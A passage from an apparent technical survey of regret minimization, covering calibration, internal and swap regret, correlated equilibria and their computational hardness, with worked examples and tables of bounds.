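Foster and Vohra call these the flow conservation equations. If p(i)R(i, j) is treated as the flow of probability from i to j, the equations require that as much flows into each action as out of it. They always have a solution. Suppose there are three actions, and the only positive regrets are 10 for playing 1 instead of 2, 5 for playing 2 instead of 3, and 2 for playing 3 instead of 1. The solution is p = (1/8, 1/4, 5/8), which makes each of the three flows equal to 1.25 and puts most of the probability on action 3, the action with the least regret.

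To see why this keeps internal regret low, follow the sum of the squares of all the R(i, j). In one round, S(i, j) changes by p(i)[ℓ(i) − ℓ(j)], so to first order the sum of squares changes by

2 Σᵢ Σⱼ R(i, j) p(i) [ℓ(i) − ℓ(j)].

The terms containing ℓ(i) add up to 2ℓ(i) [p(i) Σⱼ R(i, j) − Σⱼ p(j) R(j, i)], and the flow equations make the expression in brackets zero. The first-order change is therefore zero whatever losses the adversary picks. The second-order change is at most Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i)² [ℓ(i) − ℓ(j)]² ≤ k. After T rounds the sum of squares is at most kT, so no single regret exceeds √(kT).

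Foster and Vohra estimate the second-order term a little less tightly and state the bound as √(2kT). For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, their bound is about 0.045 per round, compared with 0.03 for the external regret of exponential weights. The gap widens with more actions because their bound grows with √k, while the exponential weights bound grows with √(ln k).

Low internal regret gives calibration when the k actions are forecasts on a fine grid and the loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Suppose the forecaster says 70% on 100 days and it rains on 50 of them. Its loss on those days is 50 × 0.09 + 50 × 0.49 = 29, whereas saying 50% would have lost 25. The saving of 4 equals 100 × 0.2², the number of days times the squared gap between the forecast and the true frequency. The saving always takes this form because the average outcome is the forecast that minimises squared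 loss. A persistent gap therefore creates internal regret, so a forecaster with low internal regret can have only small gaps, apart from rounding to the grid. The average squared gap is of order k√(k/T), plus a term for the grid spacing. Foster and Vohra refine the grid slowly enough that both terms go to zero.

*High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) turns this link into an exact equality for proper scoring rules, which are losses whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the average outcome. If the comparator may replace each forecast with any other, on or off the grid, swap regret under such a loss equals the calibration error in the corresponding measure of distance. For squared loss, that measure is the squared difference between a forecast and the average outcome over the rounds in which it was made.

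Any player can make calibrated forecasts, whatever the others do. If all players do so and best-respond to their forecasts, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability tending to one. With more than two players, each must forecast the joint actions of all the others.

The result also gives a reason to doubt calibration as a way to judge forecasters. As Foster and Hart observe, passing a test is little evidence of expertise if anyone can pass it without knowing anything about the weather. The theorem about games is unaffected, because its forecasts only have to be good enough to act on.

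A fine grid takes a lot of computation, however. Perchet notes that the forecaster has to solve a system of linear equations in every round, with one unknown per grid point, and that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of actions the opponent has. Often a coarse grid is enough. In matching pennies, a player who wants to match can use just two forecasts for the chance of tails, 1/4 and 3/4, and play heads after the lower and tails after the higher. Over the rounds with a given forecast, the true frequency of tails only has to be on the same side of 1/2 as that forecast. A player can also skip forecasting and apply the flow equations directly to its own actions, which bounds its internal regret by √(2NT) however many actions the opponent has.

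### Shapley's game and regret matching

An older learning rule shows what can go wrong without calibration. In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player plays a best reply to the opponent's action frequencies over all past rounds. This is follow-the-leader applied to a game. Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and Miyasawa extended the result in 1961 to other two-player games with two actions each. In 1964 Shapley found a game with three actions each where it fails:

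| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match the column player, who wants to be one step ahead. Fictitious play cycles through the six cells in which one player scores: (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3), (3,1) and back to (1,1). It stays longer in each cell than in the one before, so the frequencies of play never converge.

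In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3, and each earns 1/3 on average. One correlated equilibrium gives probability 1/6 to each of the six cells. When the row player is told to play 1, it knows the column player is equally likely to play 1 or 2. It earns 1/2 on average by obeying, the same by switching to 2, and nothing by switching to 3. The other recommendations work the same way, so each player earns 1/2 on average.

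Although fictitious play visits exactly these cells, Foster and Vohra show that it never comes close to this equilibrium. If the six cells had nearly equal frequencies, each player would be using its three actions nearly equally often, which Shapley had proved never happens. Calibrated players can reach the equilibrium by stepping through the six cells one round at a time, with the row player forecasting an even chance of 1 and 2 before it plays 1, and making similar forecasts before its other actions. But calibration doesn't guarantee this, because the players might instead reach the Nash equilibrium, which is also a correlated equilibrium.

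Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* presents regret matching, a rule about as simple as fictitious play that does approach the set of correlated equilibria. A player who has just played j computes, for each alternative k, the average amount per round it would have gained by playing k whenever it played j. If this amount is positive, the player switches to k with a probability equal to the amount divided by a constant μ; otherwise it does not switch to k. With the remaining probability, it plays j again. For instance, if μ is 5 and the average regrets are 0.1 for one alternative and 0.05 for another, the player switches to the first with probability 2%, switches to the second with probability 1%, and repeats its last action with probability 97%.

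The constant must be large enough that the player always has some chance of repeating their last action. Hart and Mas-Colell show why with a game in which two players each choose one of two actions and want their choices to match. If they start with different actions and always switch when they regret their last choice, both switch at once, fail to match again, and can continue like this forever. If each sometimes repeats their last action, one will eventually switch while the other stays.

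Regret matching does not require solving the flow equations, but its guarantee is weaker. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if every player uses it, the record of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. If only one player uses it, an opponent who knows the rule can keep that player's regrets positive. To guarantee low internal regret against any opponent, the player has to solve the flow equations in every round, and the player's average regrets then shrink in proportion to 1/√T. The two methods are closely related because the flow equations give the long-run action frequencies of a player who keeps switching according to regret matching while the regrets stay fixed.

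If the record of play under regret matching entered the set of correlated equilibria and stayed there, all regrets would be zero and every player would repeat its last action forever, so the players would have settled on a pure Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, the record keeps leaving the set, though by ever smaller amounts.

### How quickly forecasts can become calibrated

With two outcomes, researchers usually measure the total calibration error, Σ_q n(q) |ρ(q) − q|, where q is the forecast chance of rain, n(q) the number of times q was forecast, and ρ(q) the actual frequency of rain at those times. Foster and Vohra's upper bound on the expected error was of order T^(2/3). *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) recounts one derivation of the exponent. With m grid points, random fluctuations contribute an error of order √(mT), and rounding to the grid contributes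 T/m. The two are equal, at order T^(2/3), when m is about T^(1/3).

Fair coin flips give a lower bound of order √T, and for two decades nobody improved on either this or the T^(2/3) upper bound. Qiao and Valiant raised the lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, raised it to T^0.54389 and gave the first upper bound below T^(2/3), but did not specify how far below. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. For a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the best possible error is between about 1,800 and 9,500, compared with 10,000 under the classical upper bound.

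The proofs of both bounds use a game played on a row of cells. In each round, one player points to an empty cell and the other fills it with a plus or a minus. Before filling it, the second player may erase any minuses to its left and any pluses to its right, and tries to finish the game with as few signs as possible. Each cell represents a small range of probabilities, and a sign represents the forecaster's accumulated error there. A plus means that outcomes have exceeded the forecast. The forecaster can reduce this error by repeating the forecast when the true probability is lower, which corresponds to erasing a plus to the right of the chosen cell. Dagan and colleagues proved that good strategies for the second player yield forecasters with low calibration error, and that good strategies for the first player yield lower bounds on that error.

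Part of the difficulty is that this measure treats nearly identical forecasts as separate. If it rains on half of all days, saying 50% every day gives an error of zero. But if the forecaster changes the number by a different tiny amount each day, every forecast is in a group of its own, and the error rises to about T/2. Smooth calibration error avoids this by letting errors at nearby forecasts offset each other. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, proved that the best possible rate for smooth calibration error is of order √T. They also report that a deterministic forecaster can achieve it, so Oakes's result does not carry over to smooth calibration. The weaker measure suits people whose responses change gradually with the forecast. Foster and Vohra's players best-respond, and the picnic planner changes her decision abruptly at 10%, so their guarantees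 rely on the stricter measure.

With d possible outcomes, a grid with spacing ε has roughly (1/ε)^d points, and methods based on such grids need about that many rounds to bring the average error down to ε. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) removed the exponential dependence on d by building on new swap-regret algorithms for very large action sets. Its forecaster combines about (log d)/ε² simple forecasters and picks one at random each round. Each simple forecaster reports how often every outcome occurred in a recent window, and the window length differs between forecasters.

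Past frequencies can predict badly if outcomes come in long runs, such as a month of one outcome followed by a month of another. Outcomes then vary less within a shorter window than they do overall. Peng measures this variation by entropy. Wherever past frequencies predict badly, the average entropy drops noticeably from one window length to the next shorter one. Since the entropy is at most log d, it can drop this much at only a few window lengths, and forecasts based on most of the others are accurate.

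Fishelson and colleagues showed that a nearly identical forecaster is a swap-regret algorithm built from follow-the-leader, and extended the result to other kinds of forecasts and measures of error. They also proved that the number of rounds needed for calibration must grow exponentially with some power of 1/ε if d is large enough. Best-responding to calibrated forecasts gives low swap regret, so a faster method of calibration would contradict known lower bounds for swap regret.

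In October 2026 Fishelson and Mohri improved the upper bound again. Their forecaster averages past outcomes with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, starting from the most recent. It stores each average and draws its forecast from the stored ones using the same weights. The table compares the bounds for 50,000 possible outcomes, about the size of a language model's vocabulary, and an average error of 0.1. The figures assume that the unknown constants in the exponents are 1 and ignore logarithmic factors there.

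| Method | Rounds needed | For d = 50,000 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of forecasts | (1/ε)^d | 10^50,000 |
| Peng | d^(1/ε²) | 10^470 |
| Fishelson and Mohri | d^(1/ε) | 10^47 |

The progress is enormous, but even the smallest number is far too large to be practical. These are worst-case guarantees, and forecasts may become calibrated much sooner on ordinary data. Users may also need less than full calibration. When there are only two possible outcomes, Fishelson and Mohri point to weaker criteria that forecasters can satisfy faster and that still keep every decision maker's external or swap regret low.

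### The objection that correlated equilibrium promises too little

Players in a correlated equilibrium may not be playing a Nash equilibrium, and their payoffs may be low. Foster and Vohra's converse shows that in most games, calibration alone cannot narrow down which correlated equilibrium the players reach. In the game of chicken, calibrated drivers might obey a traffic light, for an average payoff of 1/2 each, or play the Nash equilibrium in which they sometimes crash and average 0 each.

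Hart and Mas-Colell argue against expecting learners to reach Nash equilibrium. Nash equilibrium requires players to act independently, but players who learn from the same history have a natural way to coordinate. The set of Nash equilibria also has a complicated shape, whereas a list of linear inequalities describes the set of correlated equilibria. When a game is given as a table of payoffs, one can therefore compute a correlated equilibrium efficiently, while no efficient method is known for computing a Nash equilibrium. For games whose strategies are points in a polytope, however, Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

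The objection about payoffs is harder to answer. In the game with A⁻ and B⁻, each use of A⁻ instead of A adds ε to a player's regret, so players with low internal regret must almost entirely stop using the dominated actions. But they might also stop coordinating. If both then chose A or B independently at random, they would be in a Nash equilibrium where each gets a payoff of 0.5, less than the 0.7 they got with the dominated actions.

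In some games, low internal regret rules out the outcomes that are best for the players as a group. In the earlier four-action game, both players get 2 per round if they alternate between (1, 1) and (2, 2). Low external regret allows this, but low internal regret does not, because both outcomes have probability zero in every correlated equilibrium of the game. In the remaining outcomes, either one player gets 3 and the other gets 0, or both get 0, so their combined payoff is at most 3 instead of 4.

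Whether this is a drawback depends on who the players are. If they are sellers setting prices, their cooperation harms their customers. Anagnostides and colleagues note that low external regret permits collusive pricing, and that economists have proposed low swap regret as a way to limit it.

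## Algorithms for swap regret and their cost

The number of rounds needed to reach low swap regret depends mainly on the number of actions. With N actions, the standard method needs about N times as many rounds as exponential weights needs for equally low external regret. This is practical with ten actions, but not when each action is a complete plan for a long game, because there are too many such plans. Researchers have therefore looked for other methods and weaker standards for these games.

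The flow equations already keep the sum of the squares of the single regrets below NT. Swap regret sums N of these regrets, one for each action played, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most √N × √(NT) = N√T. Blum and Mansour lowered this bound to order √(TN log N) with a method that turns any algorithm for external regret into one for swap regret. With 1,000 actions and 100 million rounds, the first bound is 0.1 per round and theirs is about 0.017.

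### One learner for each action

Since the learner needs low external regret on the rounds with each action, one idea is to run N copies of exponential weights, or of any other external-regret algorithm, and assign copy i to the rounds with action i. This looks circular, because the learner must know which action it is about to play in order to choose a copy, but the action depends on which copy it follows.

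Blum and Mansour get around this by choosing probabilities that make the two choices consistent. In each round, copy i recommends a distribution over actions, in which action j has probability q(i, j). The learner then finds probabilities p that satisfy

p(j) = Σᵢ p(i) q(i, j) for every j,

or p = pQ in matrix form. Drawing an action from p now has the same effect as drawing copy i with probability p(i) and letting that copy draw the action. For a process that jumps from i to j with probability q(i, j), p is the stationary distribution, which the jumps leave unchanged. A stationary distribution always exists. As in the flow conservation equations, as much probability flows into each action as out of it.

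After seeing the losses, the learner charges copy i a loss of p(i)ℓ(j) for each action j. Copy i's expected loss is therefore p(i) Σⱼ q(i, j)ℓ(j), and the copies' losses add up to

Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ q(i, j) ℓ(j) = Σⱼ p(j) ℓ(j),

which is exactly the learner's own expected loss.

Suppose there are two actions, copy 1 recommends (0.7, 0.3) and copy 2 recommends (0.4, 0.6). The flow from action 1 to action 2, 0.3p(1), must equal the flow back, 0.4p(2), so p = (4/7, 3/7). If the losses are (1, 0), the learner's expected loss is 4/7. Copy 1 receives losses of (4/7, 0) and puts probability 0.7 on action 1, so it loses 0.4. Copy 2 receives (3/7, 0) and loses 0.4 × 3/7, or about 0.17. The two copies' losses add up to 4/7, the same as the learner's.

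The guarantee follows by adding up the copies' guarantees. Let Rᵢ be an upper bound on the external regret of copy i, and let F be any swap. Copy i does at most Rᵢ worse than any fixed action, including F(i), so

copy i's total loss ≤ Σₜ pₜ(i) ℓₜ(F(i)) + Rᵢ.

Summing over all copies gives the learner's total loss on the left side and, on the right side, the loss it would have had after the swap F plus the sum of the Rᵢ. Swap regret is therefore at most R₁ + … + R_N.

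If one bounds every Rᵢ by 2√(T ln N), the total is N times that. But each copy is charged only a fraction of the losses, so its regret is usually smaller. The regret bound for exponential weights was ηL* + (ln N)/η, where L* is the total loss of the best action. For copy i, no action can have a total loss above Σₜ pₜ(i), the expected number of rounds on which the learner plays i. These numbers add up to T. If all copies use the same learning rate η, then

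swap regret ≤ ηT + (N ln N)/η,

which equals 2√(TN ln N) when η = √(N ln N / T). Blum and Mansour obtain the same order with copies that adjust to their own losses.

These bounds guarantee an average regret of at most ε per round after 4(ln N)/ε² rounds for external regret and 4N(ln N)/ε² rounds for swap regret. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 2,800 rounds for external regret and 2.8 million for swap regret. The swap-regret learner also has to keep N² weights and find a stationary distribution in every round.

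### Bandit feedback

Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it drew from p. That action was not drawn from copy i's own distribution, and copy i may even have given it probability zero. Blum and Mansour use gains instead of losses and divide the observed gain among the copies. If the learner played k, copy i receives a fraction p(i)q(i, k)/p(k) of the gain, which is the probability that copy i would have been the one to choose k. These fractions add up to 1. Their bound on swap regret is of order N√(TN log N), so on the order of N³(log N)/ε² rounds are enough to bring average swap regret down to ε.

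Stoltz later obtained a swap regret bound of N√(T log N), with an algorithm that takes exponential time. *A Tight Lower Bound and Efficient Reduction for Swap Regret* (Ito, 2020) achieves N√T in polynomial time by giving each round's feedback to only one of the N copies, chosen at random, so that the copies divide the T rounds among them. The best bandit algorithms have external regret of order √(NT) over T rounds, so N copies with T/N rounds each have a total regret of order N × √(N × T/N) = N√T. An uneven division of the rounds doesn't increase this total, because the square root is concave.

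This method also saves time under full information, since only one copy has to update its weights in each round.

### Lower bounds

Blum and Mansour prove that worst-case swap regret is at least of order √(TN). Their adversary sets the losses of half the actions by fair coin flips and gives the other half a loss of 1/2. Once the learner has played an action 8T/N times, the adversary gives that action a loss of 1 in every later round. Without this rule, a learner could always play the same action and have swap regret of only about √(T log N).

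A learner that often plays blocked actions has large regret for that reason alone. To avoid this, it must play at least N/16 of the actions at least T/(4N) times each. Over the n rounds on which it plays one of these actions, some other action will by chance have done better by an amount of order √n. With n of order T/N, the regret summed over all these actions is of order N√(T/N) = √(TN).

Ito closed the remaining gap of √(log N). The luckiest of N actions with coin-flip outcomes typically beats the average by √(n log N) instead of √n, but an adversary that blocks actions might block the lucky ones. Ito showed that this rarely happens, which gives a lower bound of order √(TN log N), matching the upper bound up to a constant. The proof requires at least 2⁶⁴ actions and a T between 4N log N and N^(3/2)/(2⁸ log N). Ito conjectures that the upper limit on T is unnecessary.

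Both lower bounds apply to an adaptive adversary that sees the actions the learner draws, with regret measured on those actions rather than on the learner's probabilities.

Blum and Mansour also give an example that counts against swap regret as a standard, because the learner with lower swap regret plays worse. The example divides the T rounds into N equal blocks. Every action's loss is a fair coin flip, except that in block i action i has loss 1 with probability 1/2 − 1/T. A learner that knows this should play action 1 in the first block, action 2 in the second, and so on. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, its swap regret averages about 240, because in each block some other action gets luckier. A learner that always plays action 1 has swap regret of only about 77, but its expected loss is higher, by less than one unit over all 10,000 rounds.

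### Fixed points and Φ-regret

In 2008 Gordon, Greenwald and Marks found a general method that includes Blum and Mansour's as a special case. As Farina explains it, the method needs an external-regret algorithm whose "actions" are the functions in Φ, and a way to find fixed points of these functions. In round t, the algorithm recommends a function φₜ, which may be a mixture of functions in Φ. The learner then plays a fixed point of φₜ, a strategy xₜ with φₜ(xₜ) = xₜ. After seeing the losses, the learner assigns each function φ in Φ the loss that φ(xₜ) would have had.

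The external regret of the algorithm with respect to any φ is then

Σₜ [ℓₜ(φₜ(xₜ)) − ℓₜ(φ(xₜ))] = Σₜ [ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(φ(xₜ))].

The equality holds because xₜ is a fixed point of φₜ. The right side is how much lower the learner's loss would have been if it had applied φ to its own play. Taking the maximum over Φ shows that the learner's Φ-regret equals the algorithm's external regret.

In Blum and Mansour's method, φₜ is the matrix Q and xₜ is the stationary distribution p. Running exponential weights on all Nᴺ swaps would give the same bound of 2√(TN ln N), because the logarithm of Nᴺ is N ln N, but it would require Nᴺ weights. The method avoids storing that many by running separate copies of the algorithm, just as the investor avoided storing 10²⁰ weights by running a separate copy for each market condition.

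For internal regret, Φ has only N(N − 1) + 1 functions. Exponential weights on these gives a bound of about 2√(2T ln N), which for large N is much smaller than the √(NT) from the flow equations. With 1,000 actions, it is about 7.4√T instead of 31.6√T. Reducing average internal regret to a given level therefore takes nearly as few rounds as doing so for external regret. The extra factor of N in the rounds needed for swap regret comes from allowing all the replacements at once.

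Blum and Mansour also allow comparators that replace actions only on certain rounds, for example only on days after the market fell. With K replacement rules and G sets of rounds, their algorithm has regret of order √(TN log(GK)) against every combination. The rules may depend on the history of play.

### An algorithm for very large action sets

When N is very large, even one round per action is too many. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that needs a number of rounds that grows only as a power of log N. Peng and Rubinstein independently proved similar bounds at about the same time.

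The algorithm runs external-regret learners at several time scales. Suppose an external-regret learner needs M updates to bring its average regret below ε. With h levels, play lasts Mʰ rounds. For M = 10 and h = 3, that is 1,000 rounds:

| Level | Changes its distribution every | Starts afresh every |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
| 1 | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
| 2 | 1 round | 10 rounds |

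Each time a learner changes its distribution, it averages the losses since its last change and treats the result as the loss from a single round. In every round, the algorithm picks one of h levels uniformly at random and draws an action from that level's current distribution.

To see why swap regret stays low, let Lᵢ be the average loss of level i, and let Bᵢ be the average loss of a comparator that plays the best fixed action in each block of M^(h−i) rounds. In the example, the comparator for B₀ keeps one action for the whole period, the comparator for B₁ can change its action every 100 rounds, and so on. The learner at level i restarts at each of its blocks, so its external-regret guarantee gives Lᵢ ≤ Bᵢ + ε.

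Now consider what a swap could save at level i. The level keeps each distribution for M^(h−i−1) rounds. Whatever the swap does, it cannot beat the best fixed action over those rounds, so the loss after the swap is at least B_{i+1}. The saving is at most Lᵢ − B_{i+1} ≤ ε + Bᵢ − B_{i+1}. Averaged over all the levels, the intermediate terms cancel, and

average swap regret ≤ ε + (B₀ − B_h)/h ≤ ε + 1/h.

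The comparator gains each time it can choose at a finer time scale, but these gains add up to at most 1, so with many time scales the typical gain must be small. A similar argument applies to Peng's calibrated forecaster, which uses many window lengths.

With exponential weights at every level, the number of rounds is about (log N / ε²) to a power of order 1/ε. The next table compares this with running one copy of the learner per action. It uses the bounds derived above, splitting the target regret equally between the external-regret learners and the 1/h term.

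| Number of actions | Target average regret | Rounds with one copy per action | Rounds with several time scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 370 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 10²⁰ | 0.5 | 7 × 10²² | 8 × 10¹³ |
| 10²⁰ | 0.1 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10⁹⁷ |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1 | 10¹⁰⁰⁶ | 10¹³¹ |

The multi-scale algorithm is better only when the number of actions N is huge and the regret target ε is loose. According to Dagan and colleagues, ε must be well above (log log N)/(log N). Even then, the numbers in the table are far too large to be practical.

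The guarantee doesn't depend explicitly on the number of actions, so it covers infinite sets of actions if some algorithm achieves low external regret on them. Dagan and colleagues used this to prove that approximate correlated equilibria exist in a class of infinite games where this had been unknown. For games in which players move in turn, fast algorithms for external regret were already available, so one can compute an approximate correlated equilibrium at any fixed accuracy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

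This algorithm is compatible with the lower bound of √(TN), which implies that a learner needs at least on the order of N/ε² rounds, because the two results measure regret differently. The lower bound measures it on the actions the learner draws. If there are more actions than rounds, the learner may never draw the same action twice, and a swap can then replace each draw with whichever action did best in that round. Dagan and colleagues measure regret on the learner's probabilities, which removes this advantage. That is enough for correlated equilibrium as long as the umpire redraws each player's action from the distribution the player used.

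With bandit feedback and any fixed ε, their version of the algorithm needs about N rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, while earlier methods need about N².

### Why high accuracy takes exponentially many rounds

Dagan and colleagues also proved that when N is large, every learner needs a number of rounds exponential in some power of 1/ε. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the lower bound is the smaller of exp(ε^(−1/6)) and N/ε² rounds, even against an oblivious adversary. Against an adaptive adversary, the exponent rises to ε^(−1/3). There is still a gap between these bounds and the upper bound, whose exponent is of order 1/ε.

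Their oblivious adversary treats actions as the vertices of a binary tree. It goes through the root-to-leaf paths from left to right, and in each round it rewards one vertex on the current path, favouring deeper ones. A learner that plays an inner vertex would therefore have earned slightly more by playing the next vertex down. But the path later moves to that vertex's right subtree. A learner that keeps playing the vertex still earns rewards then, while the vertex's left child no longer earns any, so the regret could disappear. To prevent this, the adversary gives each vertex two actions and flips a coin halfway through the vertex's time on the path to decide whether to replace one with the other. With probability 1/4, it replaces the vertex's action but did not replace the left child's action earlier, and the learner can no longer make up its regret.

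In these lower bounds, the adversary can choose each action's reward freely. In a game with a tree of moves, a player's plans share many moves, so their payoffs are related. A player's strategy can be described by d coordinates, where d grows with the size of the tree, while the number of complete plans grows exponentially with d. This left some hope for a learner that needs a number of rounds polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

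Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that no such learner exists. Guaranteeing low swap regret to an accuracy of one over some polynomial in d takes a number of rounds exponential in some power of d. This holds even if payoffs are linear, the adversary is oblivious and the learner has unlimited computing power. Players who learn independently by minimizing swap regret therefore have no guarantee of approaching a correlated equilibrium of such a game in a reasonable time.

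### Smaller sets of deviations

One response is to allow fewer deviations. Linear swap regret compares the learner with every linear function that maps its set of strategies into itself. If strategies are probability distributions over N actions, these functions are the matrices Q, and linear swap regret is the same as swap regret. In a game with a tree of moves, linear functions are only a small part of all swaps, but they include the constant functions, so linear swap regret is still at least as strict a standard as external regret.

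Fixed points of linear functions are easy to compute because they are solutions of linear equations. In 2025 Daskalakis, Farina and others gave the first efficient algorithms for linear swap regret on general convex sets. By 2026, algorithms had reduced total linear swap regret to order d√T for d-dimensional convex sets.

Fixed points of a nonlinear function φ can be hard to find, but a learner that randomises doesn't need one. It can start from any strategy x₁, apply φ repeatedly to get x₂ = φ(x₁), x₃ = φ(x₂) and so on, and then play one of the first k strategies uniformly at random. On average, φ moves these strategies by (x_{k+1} − x₁)/k, because the intermediate terms cancel. When losses are linear, the learner's expected loss therefore differs from the loss after applying φ by O(1/k). Anagnostides and colleagues describe efficient algorithms of this general type for larger sets of deviations,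 such as low-degree polynomials.

Some infinite action sets are simple enough for a learner to achieve sublinear regret against every swap. Suppose the learner picks a number between 0 and 1, and a small change in that number changes the loss by at most the same amount. Rounding to m grid points adds about T/m to the regret, and Blum and Mansour's method on the grid has swap regret of order √(Tm log m). Choosing m to balance these two terms gives a total of about T^(2/3). If the losses are also convex, a method from 2026 achieves order √T up to logarithmic factors, which is nearly optimal.

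### Computing a correlated equilibrium

Instead of the players learning an equilibrium, someone who knows the whole game could compute one and act as mediator. The lower bounds on learning don't rule this out. But the linear inequalities that make the computation easy for a game given as a payoff table would have exponentially many variables for a long game.

In October 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues published a result showing that the problem is PPAD-complete for polytope games. In these games, each player's strategies form a region with flat faces, and payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm solves the hardest problems in the class, which include finding a Nash equilibrium and finding a fixed point of a continuous function.

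The proof uses fixed sets. A finite set S is a fixed set of a function f if every point in S is an average of the points f(x) for x in S. For example, if f rotates a square by a quarter turn, the four corners form a fixed set, although only the centre is a fixed point.

Fixed sets arise from a game in which one player chooses x to be close to y and the other chooses y to be close to f(x), with squared distance as the loss. In a correlated equilibrium, each recommended x must equal the average of y given x, since otherwise the first player would reduce their loss by moving to that average. Similarly, each recommended y must equal the average of f(x) given y. Every recommended x is therefore an average of values f(x′) at recommended points x′, so the recommended points x form a fixed set.

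The remaining step is to show that finding a fixed set is as hard as finding a fixed point. Replace f with a slower function that moves each point x only a small fraction α of the way to f(x). Suppose k points form a cycle under the slower function. Each step has length at most α, so all the points lie within kα of one another, and f must move them all by nearly the same amount in nearly the same direction. The moves around a cycle add up to zero, so each move must be close to zero, and every point in the cycle is nearly a fixed point of f.

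General fixed sets are harder than cycles because each point can be an average of many others. The proof handles them by running slow versions of f at many speeds at once. The researchers had proved weaker results themselves, and OpenAI's Astra GPT-6.0 model supplied the multi-speed argument.

The hardness results depend on the accuracy required and on the support size, which is the number of strategy profiles that the umpire might recommend. The clearest case is the game with squared distances. For any polynomial limit on the support size, computing the equilibrium is PPAD-hard at some accuracy of the form d^(−c), even with two players. The accuracy has to be high relative to the support size, because approximate fixed sets are easy to find without a tight limit on their size. The points reached by applying f about 1/ε times from any starting point form one with error ε.

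For polytope games, let n be the length of the game's description, and again limit the support size to some polynomial in n. The problem is then PPAD-hard

- at accuracy 2^(−poly(n)), meaning an error that is exponentially small in some polynomial of n;
- at accuracy n^(−c) for some constant c, if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true.

Both results hold with a constant number of players.

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein introduced this conjecture in 2016. It concerns circuits whose gates perform simple operations, such as adding or comparing two numbers between 0 and 1, and whose wires may form loops. The task is to assign a value to every wire so that each gate's output is roughly correct. This is PPAD-hard for some constant tolerance, and the conjecture is that it remains PPAD-hard even if a small constant fraction of the gates may be completely wrong. *Fisher Markets with Approximately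 Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves that the conjecture is equivalent to a version with simpler gates. The fraction has to be small, since *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit values above which some versions of the problem have efficient algorithms.

The conjecture matters here because an approximate equilibrium limits only the average error over all the gates, so a few gates could still be badly wrong. Without the conjecture, the proof has to rule this out by making the average error very small, which requires exponential accuracy in the game. Under the conjecture, a few wrong gates don't make the problem easier, so a constant average error is enough, and polynomial accuracy in the game suffices.

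OpenAI recently announced a proof of the conjecture. If the proof is correct, the result at accuracy n^(−c) holds unconditionally, but Anagnostides and colleagues keep the condition in their theorem until human experts have verified the proof.

Despite these results, it is still unknown whether any method can efficiently compute a highly accurate correlated equilibrium in games with a tree of moves, whose strategy sets are polytopes of a special kind. The multi-scale algorithm finds one efficiently at any fixed accuracy, but no learner can guarantee high accuracy in polynomial time. Anagnostides and colleagues report that highly accurate correlated equilibria can be computed efficiently in Markov games, in which players move through a series of shared states, if the number of players is fixed and play ends after a set number of steps.

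## Policy regret and the reactions of the environment

The algorithms described so far keep regret low on the losses that occurred. But if the environment reacts to the learner, low regret no longer shows that the learner chose well. Arora and colleagues argue that the standard definitions of regret then lose much of their meaning, and they propose policy regret instead.

### Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma

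In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Suppose a learner plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

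A learner that always defects gets 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other 99, for a total of 20.8. Against the moves the opponent actually made, always cooperating would have earned 0.6 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so external regret is 0. Swap regret is also 0, because a learner that uses only one action can only swap it for another fixed action. But a learner that had cooperated throughout would have earned 60, because the opponent would have cooperated too. Policy regret is therefore 60 − 20.8 = 39.2.

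A learner cooperates in all 100 rounds, its opponent does the same, and the learner earns 60. Defecting against those same moves by the opponent would have earned 100, so the learner's external regret is 40.

| Learner | Payoff | External regret | Swap regret | Policy regret against constant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 20.8 | 0 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Always cooperates | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

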